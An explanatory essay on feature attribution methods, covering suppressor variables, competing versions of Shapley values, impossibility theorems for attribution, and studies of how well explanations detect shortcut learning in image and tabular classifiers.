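Pattern, M-plots and FIRM all measure whether the output varies with a feature across real cases. In the data with the suppressor, the output doesn't vary with X₂, because the classifier has removed from X₁ everything that X₂ could predict. The optimal output is proportional to Y + R, and both Y and R are independent of X₂.

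For a linear model with one output, Pattern multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ_X:

$$a = \Sigma_X\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(X, f(X)).$$

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this only rescales the weights, so one can read them directly. Haufe and colleagues prove that only the pattern lets one write the data as a multiple of the model's output plus noise uncorrelated with that output. (The general formula also divides by the variance of the output, which does not affect the proportions.) *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, uses the method to find which areas of the cortex contributed to its speech decoder.

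An obvious objection to calling this an explanation of the model is that anyone could have calculated it from the data without training a model. Ordinary least squares sets the weights to Σ_X⁻¹ Cov(X, Y), so multiplying them by Σ_X leaves Cov(X, Y), the covariance of each feature with the target. Haufe and colleagues mention this equivalence themselves.

When a model is not optimal, Pattern does depend on the model, but it can then violate the SAP. Suppose a penalty on large weights had shrunk the weight of X₂ to half its optimal size. The model would remove only half of the predictable noise, so its output would be correlated with X₂, and Pattern would give X₂ a non-zero score. This score is useful because it shows that irrelevant noise remains in the output, but it isn't evidence that X₂ is associated with Y. Pattern can also give a high score to a feature the model doesn't use, if that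 feature is correlated with one it does use.

### Why removing features doesn't settle the matter

Researchers usually check an explanation with a faithfulness metric, which removes or scrambles the high-scoring features and measures how much the model's performance drops. Haufe and colleagues object that these metrics have the same weakness as the methods they are supposed to test.

Permutation importance shows why. The squared error of the classifier is

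$$E[(Y-f)^2] = 1 - 2E[Yf] + E[f^2].$$

Shuffling X₂ leaves E[Yf] unchanged because X₂ is unrelated to Y. But E[f²] contains the term 2w₁w₂Cov(X₁, X₂), which is about −0.51 and represents the noise that cancels between the two features. Shuffling X₂ removes this cancellation and raises the error by 0.51. Shuffling X₁ also removes it and breaks the link between X₁ and Y, which adds 2w₁ = 1.41 and brings the total increase to 1.91.

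Shuffling X₂ reduces accuracy from 97 to 81 percent. This is below the 87 percent that X₁ achieves alone, because the classifier now subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. In the data where X₂ is informative, shuffling it reduces accuracy from 92 to 77 percent. The losses are about 16 and 15 percentage points, so the size of the loss does not show whether X₂ is informative.

X₂ also looks important when it is removed in other ways. Pixel flipping replaces the highlighted inputs with a neutral value, and setting X₂ to 0 in every case lowers accuracy from 97 to 87 percent. Some metrics retrain the model after the removal to avoid testing it on unnatural inputs, but accuracy still can't exceed 87 percent with X₁ alone. An explanation that gives X₂ a score of zero, as the SAP requires, will therefore appear to have missed an important feature.

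The measurements correctly show that the model predicts worse without X₂, and this is the right number for deciding which sensors to keep. But a drop in performance doesn't prove that the feature is related to the target.

### Does the model use the suppressor?

One can argue that the methods are right to give X₂ a nonzero score, because its weight is −0.71 and the output depends on it. A score of zero would misrepresent the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) partly accept this argument in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They distinguish features that influence a model's decision from features associated with the target, and they acknowledge that most methods are meant to find the former. Their concern is that people will misread the scores. For example, if a disease marker has different normal levels in men and women, a model may need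 the patient's sex to interpret the marker, and a clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

An even simpler example from Haufe and colleagues shows that "using a feature" is itself ambiguous. Let X₂ be independent of Y, and let

$$X_1 = Y - X_2, \qquad f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y.$$

The model recovers the target perfectly. Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2 and the output is 1. Changing only the model's input for X₂ from 3 to 4 raises the output to 2. But if X₂ is a cause of X₁ and changes from 3 to 4 in the world, X₁ falls to −3 and the output stays at 1. For the same reason, the breakfast patient's output stayed at 0.03 when his real breakfast changed.

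So the model uses X₂ in the sense that its formula contains X₂ and its predictions would get worse without it. But people with different values of X₂ don't tend to get different outputs, and changing X₂ in the world wouldn't change anyone's output. A regulator who asks whether a hiring model uses age may well mean "uses" in one of these last two senses. When a time limit lowered older applicants' test scores, age was a suppressor, and the five points for age kept the predictions from depending on it.

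The last of these senses also requires the causal graph. Suppose X₂ is one microphone's recording of a machine's hum, and X₁ is another microphone's recording of a voice minus the same hum. (The sign depends only on how the cables are connected.) The data and the function are the same as before, but the hum is now a common cause of both recordings. Covering the X₂ microphone changes X₂ but not X₁, which ruins the output. Whether changing X₂ in the world affects the output therefore depends on whether X₂ causes the noise in X₁ or the two share a cause. Recordings from normal operation can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many there are.

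### Where the argument is weakest

Haufe and colleagues argue from suppressors that anyone who uses feature attributions for diagnosis, discovery or finding interventions implicitly assumes the SAP. They conclude that methods without the SAP cannot reliably serve any of these purposes.

The calculations above show that good models give weight to suppressors and that many popular methods include this weight in the explanations they give users. It is less clear how often this matters. Haufe and colleagues give plausible examples, such as a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs age to determine whether a reading is high. In images, lighting and weather could be suppressors. These examples show only that suppressors can occur, and the case with c = 0.2 shows that some of them hardly affect the model.

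The claim that every purpose requires the SAP is harder to defend. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that X₂ is in use, as Haufe and colleagues recognise. So does anyone who wants to know whether the model will work elsewhere. If the noise correlation in a new hospital were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 97 to 74 percent because it depends on X₂. An explanation that gave X₂ a score of zero would hide that dependence.

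The argument is stronger for the other purposes. A suppressor is a bad candidate for an intervention because changing it has no effect on Y. In scientific discovery, a high score misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the feature is related to the disease. However, the SAP would also rule out features that are informative only in combination with others, and a scientist may want to find those.

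Another weakness of the SAP is that it is very easy to satisfy. Suppose X₂ contains a trace of the signal, so X₂ = 0.1Y + N₂, and everything else stays the same. X₂ alone now achieves 56 percent accuracy, and the optimal weights are 0.73 and −0.69. Because X₂ is associated with the target, a large score for it satisfies the SAP. But its weight is negative even though the association is positive, and almost all of that weight still cancels noise. Lubin described this kind of variable in 1957. Exact independence is probably rare in real data, so a test that detects only exact suppressors will miss most misleading scores.

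Weichwald and colleagues offer a better way to deal with this, at least for experiments with a randomised stimulus. They test whether each feature varies with the stimulus and whether it helps to decode the stimulus when the other features are known, rather than relying on a single score. They applied both tests to recordings of electrical brain activity from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in some higher areas of the cortex varied with the instruction but added nothing to the decoding, so the instruction affected them only indirectly, through other brain processes. The researchers would have missed the response in these areas if they had looked only at the decoder, and they could not have told direct effects from indirect ones by looking only at each rhythm separately.

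### Simple models have the same problem

Using a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, as some researchers recommend, does not avoid the problem. The calculations so far have all been about linear models, which are usually the first example of such models. The suppressor's weight was visible, but even its exact value would not reveal what it was for.

The same applies to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Clark and others that demonstrates this, and a small example is enough to see why. If X₂ is independent of Y and

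$$X_1 = Y + X_2^2,$$

then the perfect model is f = X₁ − X₂². Its curve for X₂ is a parabola with a peak at zero, and a reader would naturally conclude that medium values of X₂ go with high values of Y. In fact Y has the same distribution at every value of X₂.

Models with few non-zero weights are easier to check because there are fewer features to investigate, but a suppressor can be among the features that remain. Removing the suppressor reduces accuracy, which fell from 97 to 87 percent for the two-feature classifier.

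A simple model has the advantage that its weights can be interpreted correctly. In the breakfast example, the optimal model is a logistic regression, and the coefficient of carbohydrate intake is −0.16. Each additional gram of carbohydrate is therefore associated with about 15 percent lower odds of diabetes among patients with the same glucose reading. A doctor who overlooks the restriction to patients with the same reading will think that a large breakfast is a sign of health.

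## What can be answered from the model alone?

Haufe and colleagues' case against explaining the function alone has limits, because some questions about a model concern only that function. Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without knowing where the training data came from or what causes what.

### Questions the function settles

We can tell from the model alone whether its output depends on a given input. For the hiring model f(T, A) = T + 5A, two runs with the same test score and different values of A are enough, because any difference between the outputs proves that the model uses age. Proving that a model ignores age is harder, because it might use age only for test scores above 90, and someone who never tried such scores would miss it. Looking inside the model helps, since a decision tree that never splits on age ignores it, as does a linear model whose weight for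 age is zero.

The function also determines how the output changes near a given case. For the breakfast patient, with carbohydrate intake held at 60, the output rises from 0.03 at a glucose value of 125 to 0.21 at 130 and 0.66 at 135. We can calculate these outputs from the function without knowing anything about the training data.

Finally, the function determines which nearby inputs flip the output. Haufe and colleagues accept that counterfactual methods find such inputs correctly, and object only to the assumption that the real outcome would change too. But "nearby" requires a measure of distance. If one gram of carbohydrate counts as much as one unit of glucose, the shortest way to an output of 0.5 is to add about 7 to the patient's glucose and subtract about 3 from the carbohydrate. If distance is measured in standard deviations, the shortest way is to add about 7 and subtract about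 4. Standard deviations come from the data, so the second calculation already depends on the distribution, although here it makes little difference.

### A left-out feature needs a stand-in

It makes a large difference for Shapley values, which compare the model's output with and without a feature. The hiring model can't run without a number for age, so someone has to decide which number to use when age is "absent".

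One could use the age of one reference applicant. The score for an older applicant's age is then 5 if the reference applicant is under 50, and 0 if the reference applicant is also over 50. In the earlier calculation, we averaged over all applicants and got a score of 4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed such choices across the main families of attribution methods and concluded that every method involves them.

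When features are associated, one also has to choose how to average. Let x be the case to explain, S the set of features whose values count as known, and S̄ the remaining features. The marginal and conditional expectations are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Suppose we know only the breakfast patient's glucose value, 125. The marginal expectation combines this value with every patient's breakfast, and the average output is 0.22. The conditional expectation uses only the breakfasts of patients with a reading of 125. Those patients ate more than average, about 76 grams, which explains much of their glucose, so the average output is 0.07. The two expectations are equal if the features are independent.

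Janzing and colleagues show what is at stake with a very small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value, and the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

The model ignores X₂. For the case (1, 1), the values of v are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley value of X₂ is the average of 1 − 0.5 and 1 − 1, which is 0.25. The model doesn't use X₂, but X₂ gets the same score as X₁ because knowing either one gives the same information about the model's output. The marginal Shapley value of X₂ is 0, and X₁ gets the whole 0.5.

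With less extreme data, the choice of expectation can reverse the ranking of features. The breakfast patient's conditional scores are about −0.10 for glucose and −0.02 for carbohydrate intake. The marginal scores for the same patient and model are about −0.03 and −0.08. So a doctor who doesn't know which expectation the software used can't tell which feature mattered more.

### The case for marginal averaging

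Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it with the conditional expectation. Because the conditional expectation is hard to compute, their software approximated it with the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation was the right quantity, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately made it worse.

Their argument rests on their distinction between real features and model inputs. If someone sets some of the inputs by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, because typing a different age into a computer doesn't change the test score in the next field. In Pearl's notation,

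$$E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The marginal expectation is therefore the average output after an intervention on the model input.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human activity. They took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true contribution of a feature with weight α_j, and the marginal scores came closer to it. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal scores can differ from it only through estimation error. The experiments therefore show how far apart the two versions are, but they can't determine which is right.

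Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an argument against the conditional version. For a linear model with weights β₁ and β₂ and two standardised features with correlation ρ, the conditional score of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1 + \beta_1\,(x_1 - \rho x_2)}{2}.$$

If β₁ is zero, X₁'s score still includes ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that the same scores result from averaging two cases, one where X₁ causes X₂ and one where X₂ causes X₁. He concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation. His warning is fair for anyone who reads the scores causally, but someone who only wants to know what they can learn about the output from a feature's value isn't assuming causation.

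### Impossible inputs

The usual objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on cases that can't exist. If the features are age and possession of a driving licence, it will combine a child's age with an adult's licence. Rozenfeld, who gives this example, considers this a practical problem that can be at least partly fixed, while critics think it undermines the scores.

In Janzing and colleagues' example, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, so the functions f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output in every real case. For the input (1, 1), the marginal scores of X₁ and X₂ are 0.5 and 0 under f, but 0 and 0.5 under g. This difference comes entirely from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The conditional scores are 0.25 for each feature under both functions.

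Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used this effect to hide a model's dependence on sex. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty on changes in its output when the input for sex changes. The retrained model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal score for sex fell to zero, but its conditional scores stayed similar to the original's. Presumably the network had learned to infer sex from other features, such as marital status and relationship.

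Another experiment used 10,000 generated cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In one percent of the cases, the first five features read the opposite value, which made those cases outliers. An outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest scores. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Conditional scores failed much less often. Combining features from different cases had created new outliers, and the marginal scores reflected the model's output on them.

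How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. The functions f and g are indistinguishable only as long as X₁ and X₂ agree. If these are readings from two sensors and one sensor breaks, f and g give different outputs, and only the marginal scores show in advance which sensor the model depends on. But the model was not trained on such inputs, so its behaviour there can be erratic. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might tend to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. If an explanation method blacks out pixels to represent their absence, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a picture of a real dog.

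*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with conditional averaging, a feature's score depends on which other features are included. In Janzing and colleagues' example, X₁ gets a conditional score of 0.5 if it is the only feature, 0.25 if X₂ is included, and about 0.17 if a third identical column is added, although the model behaves the same each time. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for the same sensitive feature if only one of them included a proxy for it.

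The conditional expectation is also hard to estimate. It can require a different conditional distribution for every subset of features, and 20 features have about a million subsets. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, found that methods that assume a particular form of distribution are the most accurate if that form is nearly correct. If the distribution is unknown, they recommend generative models, or regressions similar in form to the model being explained.

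Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They still intervene on the input but run the model only on inputs from the region where real data lie. Two of them co-wrote the defence of marginal averaging with Janzing. They now accept that the model's behaviour outside this region may be irrelevant in practice, but still find conditional scores misleading because these depend too much on the data distribution.

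### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data, and say the user has to choose between them based on the application.

One study trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, as a bank might. It ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced the features with their averages one at a time in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable, because replacing a feature with its average changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The result is still useful to someone who wants to change the output, because following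 conditional scores may lead them to change a feature the model ignores.

To illustrate explaining the data, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the conditional scores also credited genes the lasso had dropped. Using an elastic net instead can have a similar effect, because it spreads its weights, and therefore the marginal scores, over correlated genes.

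Assigning credit to features the model doesn't use can also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it is associated with the inputs. If a firm had removed a protected attribute from a model, the same calculation could show whether the output still varies with that attribute.

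Chen and colleagues are right that the two versions answer different questions, but calling conditional scores "true to the data" overstates what they show. In the two-feature classifier, conditional scores gave half the credit to a suppressor that was independent of the target. They also give credit to a gene that has no effect on the drug response if it is correlated with one that does. More accurately, they describe how the model's output varies with the information in the features.

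### Adding a causal graph

Both versions ignore the causes of the associations between features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include them by treating the known features as the result of an intervention in the world:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

Janzing and colleagues use the same expression to mean setting the model's input values, whereas for Heskes and colleagues, setting a feature also changes the features it influences.

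The linear model f = βx₂, where the average of X₂ given X₁ = x₁ is αx₁, shows how marginal, conditional and causal scores can differ. Marginal averaging gives X₁ a score of 0 and conditional averaging gives it αβx₁/2, whatever the causal graph. The causal score is αβx₁/2 if X₁ influences X₂, and 0 if X₂ influences X₁ or the two only share a hidden cause. The function and the distribution of the features are identical in all three cases, so the correct causal score depends on the graph.

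Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington from the season and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attributed both predictions to the temperature in nearly the same way. Causal scores attributed them partly to the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

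*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional expectation and instead uses causal knowledge to restrict the orderings, averaging only over those in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally, but it requires only partial knowledge of the causal graph. In the paper's analysis of census data, age, sex, race and native country come before eight other features, such as education and occupation. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts much of what the later features contain.

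The breakfast patient shows how much these choices matter. Breakfast influences glucose, and glucose doesn't influence breakfast. Setting carbohydrate intake to 60 in the world therefore leaves the average output at 0.150, while setting glucose to 125 leaves everyone's breakfast unchanged and gives 0.223. The scores for the four versions are:

| Shapley values | Carbohydrate intake | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
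| Marginal | −0.084 | −0.032 |
| Conditional | −0.020 | −0.096 |
| Causal | −0.094 | −0.021 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −0.116 |

Causal Shapley values can differ from a feature's total effect on the prediction, although Heskes and colleagues describe them as explaining that effect. Changing breakfast in the world has no effect on the average output, yet breakfast has the larger causal score. The score averages over two orderings. In one, breakfast is set first and doesn't change the average output. In the other, glucose is already fixed at 125, and setting breakfast to 60 lowers the output by 0.19. The asymmetric score uses only the first ordering, so it is zero.

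However, asymmetric scores can be fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a score of 1/4. If someone declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second.

All four versions explain the model's output. Other methods, such as cc-Shapley and do-Shapley, apply causal graphs to the target instead.

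### Where the dispute stands

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) call marginal averaging dominant and note that the most commonly used software packages compute it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use it by default.

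Researchers have not reached the same agreement. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as the standard version and leaves marginal ones aside. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reject importance measures that shuffle features without regard to their dependence, because these force the model to extrapolate. They propose three replacements. Causal knowledge is now easier to use because the package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric and causal scores. The user has to supply at least a partial causal order and, for causal scores, state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

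User preferences are unlikely to settle the matter, since an explanation can be clear because it leaves out the dependence between features that makes the data complicated. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts found clearest draws each absent feature separately, as if all of them were independent. This version produces even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

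### What scores can't show about the function

We can learn less from attribution scores than it seems, even if we care only about the function and have settled on one kind of average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

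The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. The baseline for completeness can be an average over a reference distribution. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. The theorems also require a moderately rich set of possible models, which neural networks easily provide, and a reference distribution that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the case being explained.

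A single feature is enough to see why. Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and let the case to explain be x = 5. Two models both output 7.5 when X is below 4 or above 6. Between 4 and 6 their outputs are

$$f_1(x) = 10 + (x-5), \qquad f_2(x) = 10 - (x-5).$$

Both models output 10 for this case and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 8 on average. Completeness requires the feature scores to sum to the difference, and X is the only feature, so every complete method that uses this average gives X a score of 2 in both models. But a small increase in X raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The jumps at 4 and 6 keep the arithmetic simple, but steep slopes, which a neural network can produce, would work too. If the output also includes a separate function of each other feature, added to the function of X, the marginal SHAP score of X is still 2.

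Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises with X, and answers "yes" with probability p when the score is 2. They are correct with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, as they would if the person ignored the score and tossed a coin.

The same reasoning applies to more practical tasks. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would improve the model's output, but a positive score for income doesn't prove that it would. A suspicious feature can also score zero even if the model uses it, because the output for this case may happen to equal the average.

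The theorems are about what can happen in a rich set of models, and don't establish how often trained models behave like f₁ and f₂. They also constrain inference less if one knows more about the model. If it is linear, for example, dividing a feature's marginal score by the difference between its value and its average gives its weight, unless that difference is zero. SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorems are about what someone can infer from methods that do. They don't show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise the result.

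Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. In the example, running each model at X = 5 and X = 5.5 is enough to show whether a slightly higher X would raise the output. The first model's output rises from 10 to 10.5, and the second's falls from 10 to 9.5.

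## How can one tell whether a model relies on a shortcut?

A model can do well on all its developers' data and still fail in the hospital that buys it. One common reason is a shortcut, an association that helps prediction in the training data but fails where people use the model. To show that a model relies on a shortcut, we need to know that its output depends on some feature, which is a fact about the function the model computes. We also need to know that the feature predicts the target in the training data, which is a fact about the distribution. To tell whether the association will hold elsewhere, we need either data from elsewhere or knowledge of what causes the association.

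Confounding often produces shortcuts, but a confounded association can also be reliable. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) imagine a genetic condition that causes both the behaviour from which doctors diagnose a disease and the abnormalities visible in a scan. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the scan uses a confounded association, but one might expect it to work for other groups of patients too, because both causal links are biological. If a photographer who likes horses stamps a logo on every picture, the photographer is also a common cause, but the resulting association between logo and horse holds only in that photographer's pictures.

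### The horse and the source tag

This kind of failure gets its nickname from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards step by step, dividing it up until every pixel has a share. The neural network's largest shares were on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's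 were in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a source tag.

The team found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and that the tags were distinctive to horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

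The heatmap suggested that the classifier might depend on the source tag, the photographs showed that the tag was associated with horses, and cutting and pasting the tag proved that the classifier depended on it. We know without an experiment that horses outside the collection have no source tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the heatmaps of all horse pictures by similarity, and in one group the classifier had relied on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the task, since hurdles are a good clue for sorting pictures of show jumping but not for finding horses in fields. The same method showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that made their pictures square, which was usually plain blue. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this.

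### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues question whether LRP showed that the classifier in the horse example relied on the tag. The tag was conspicuous, so LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had never learned to use it. To test this, they took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent logo as a watermark to the upper part of some of them. In the confounded version of the data, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and a third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, on each version.

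In the confounded data, a watermark multiplies the odds of a dog by four, and its absence divides them by four. Suppose that, judging from the animal alone, the probability of a dog is 70 percent. The correct probability is then about 90 percent with the watermark and 37 percent without it, so a good model should classify the unmarked animal as a cat. In the balanced data, the correct probability is 70 percent with or without the watermark.

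The table shows how well each network did on new pictures. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | AUROC, confounded test data | AUROC, balanced test data | AUROC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

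The confounded networks had clearly learned a shortcut, and they also seem to have learned less about animals. On pictures without watermarks, they reached an AUROC of only 0.86, compared with 0.90 for networks trained on such pictures. The missing watermark alone should not cause this gap, because it should shift every picture towards "cat" by the same factor, which leaves their order and therefore the AUROC unchanged.

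Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a value of 2 means twice the usual importance. They considered several hypotheses about what drives this ratio:

- If informativeness drives it, the ratio should be high mainly for the confounded networks. It should be high even in pictures without the watermark, because its absence is just as informative.
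- If suppression matters most, the balanced networks should also have high ratios, since they may use some of the watermark's pixels to remove it from the animal.
- If novelty matters most, only networks trained without watermarks should have high ratios.
- If salience, meaning how much something stands out, matters most, the ratio should be high for every network whenever the picture contains a watermark.

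A final possibility was that none of these explains the ratio, or that several act together.

The next table gives the average ratios for watermarked pictures. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the ratio depends on whether the picture has a watermark, and how much on whether training was confounded or balanced. Deconvolution is related to the gradient, Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values, and the methods in the last two rows use no model.

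| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Explained by presence | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 54% | 3% |
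| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 39% | 0% |
| Pixel brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

These results fit the salience explanation best. The ratio is high for all networks when the watermark is present, but only about 1.0 to 1.2 for the confounded networks when it is absent. The edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours, highlights the watermark about as strongly as the attribution methods do for the balanced networks.

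The researchers also trained new networks on images with the brightness code reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same, but adding a watermark now lowered the ratio with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. It also lowered the ratio with integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of training, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance. The formula for integrated gradients partly explains these results, because it multiplies by each pixel's distance from a baseline. If the baseline is 0, a bright pixel is far from it under the usual code and close to it under the reversed one.

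In a second study, Clark and colleagues replaced the watermark with the lightness of the whole picture. They used 15,000 pictures each of animals and vehicles, and in the confounded data they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever data the network was trained on. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only if it had been informative in training, as one would hope.

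### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores are largely independent of the model, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. The figure of at most 3 percent is for all the pictures pooled, half of which have no watermark to highlight. For watermarked pictures alone, the figure estimated from the published means and standard errors ranges from about 9 percent for deconvolution to 19 percent for LRP-αβ. An auditor with only one network still couldn't learn much from a difference between 2.0 and 1.7, but an auditor who could compare that network with one known to be sound might.

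The high ratios for networks trained without watermarks aren't necessarily mistakes either. Those networks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so watermarks affected their output. They did worst on the confounded pictures, where mostly dogs had watermarks, so a watermark may even have pushed them towards "cat", the opposite of its effect on the confounded networks. The results varied a good deal between runs, however. The ratio uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

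The LRP results for the horse photographs are also hard to explain by salience alone, because LRP highlighted the tag for one classifier and the horse for the other. But the two classifiers were very different kinds of model, whereas Clark and colleagues changed only the training data.

Their design leaves other questions open. They tested small convolutional networks with each method's default settings and did not control how informative or conspicuous the animals were. They also did not test a faint watermark that predicts the class, which would have separated salience from informativeness more clearly.

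Attributions can also be insensitive to training when the data are tables rather than pictures. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on breast-cancer data, reaching 96 percent accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

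### Shortcuts nobody suspected

The shortcut in the horse example was discovered partly because anyone can see that a source tag is irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, j.

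They began by testing directly whether each model depended on the added signal, using the score

$$P\big(\text{output is } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{output is not } j \text{ without it}\big).$$

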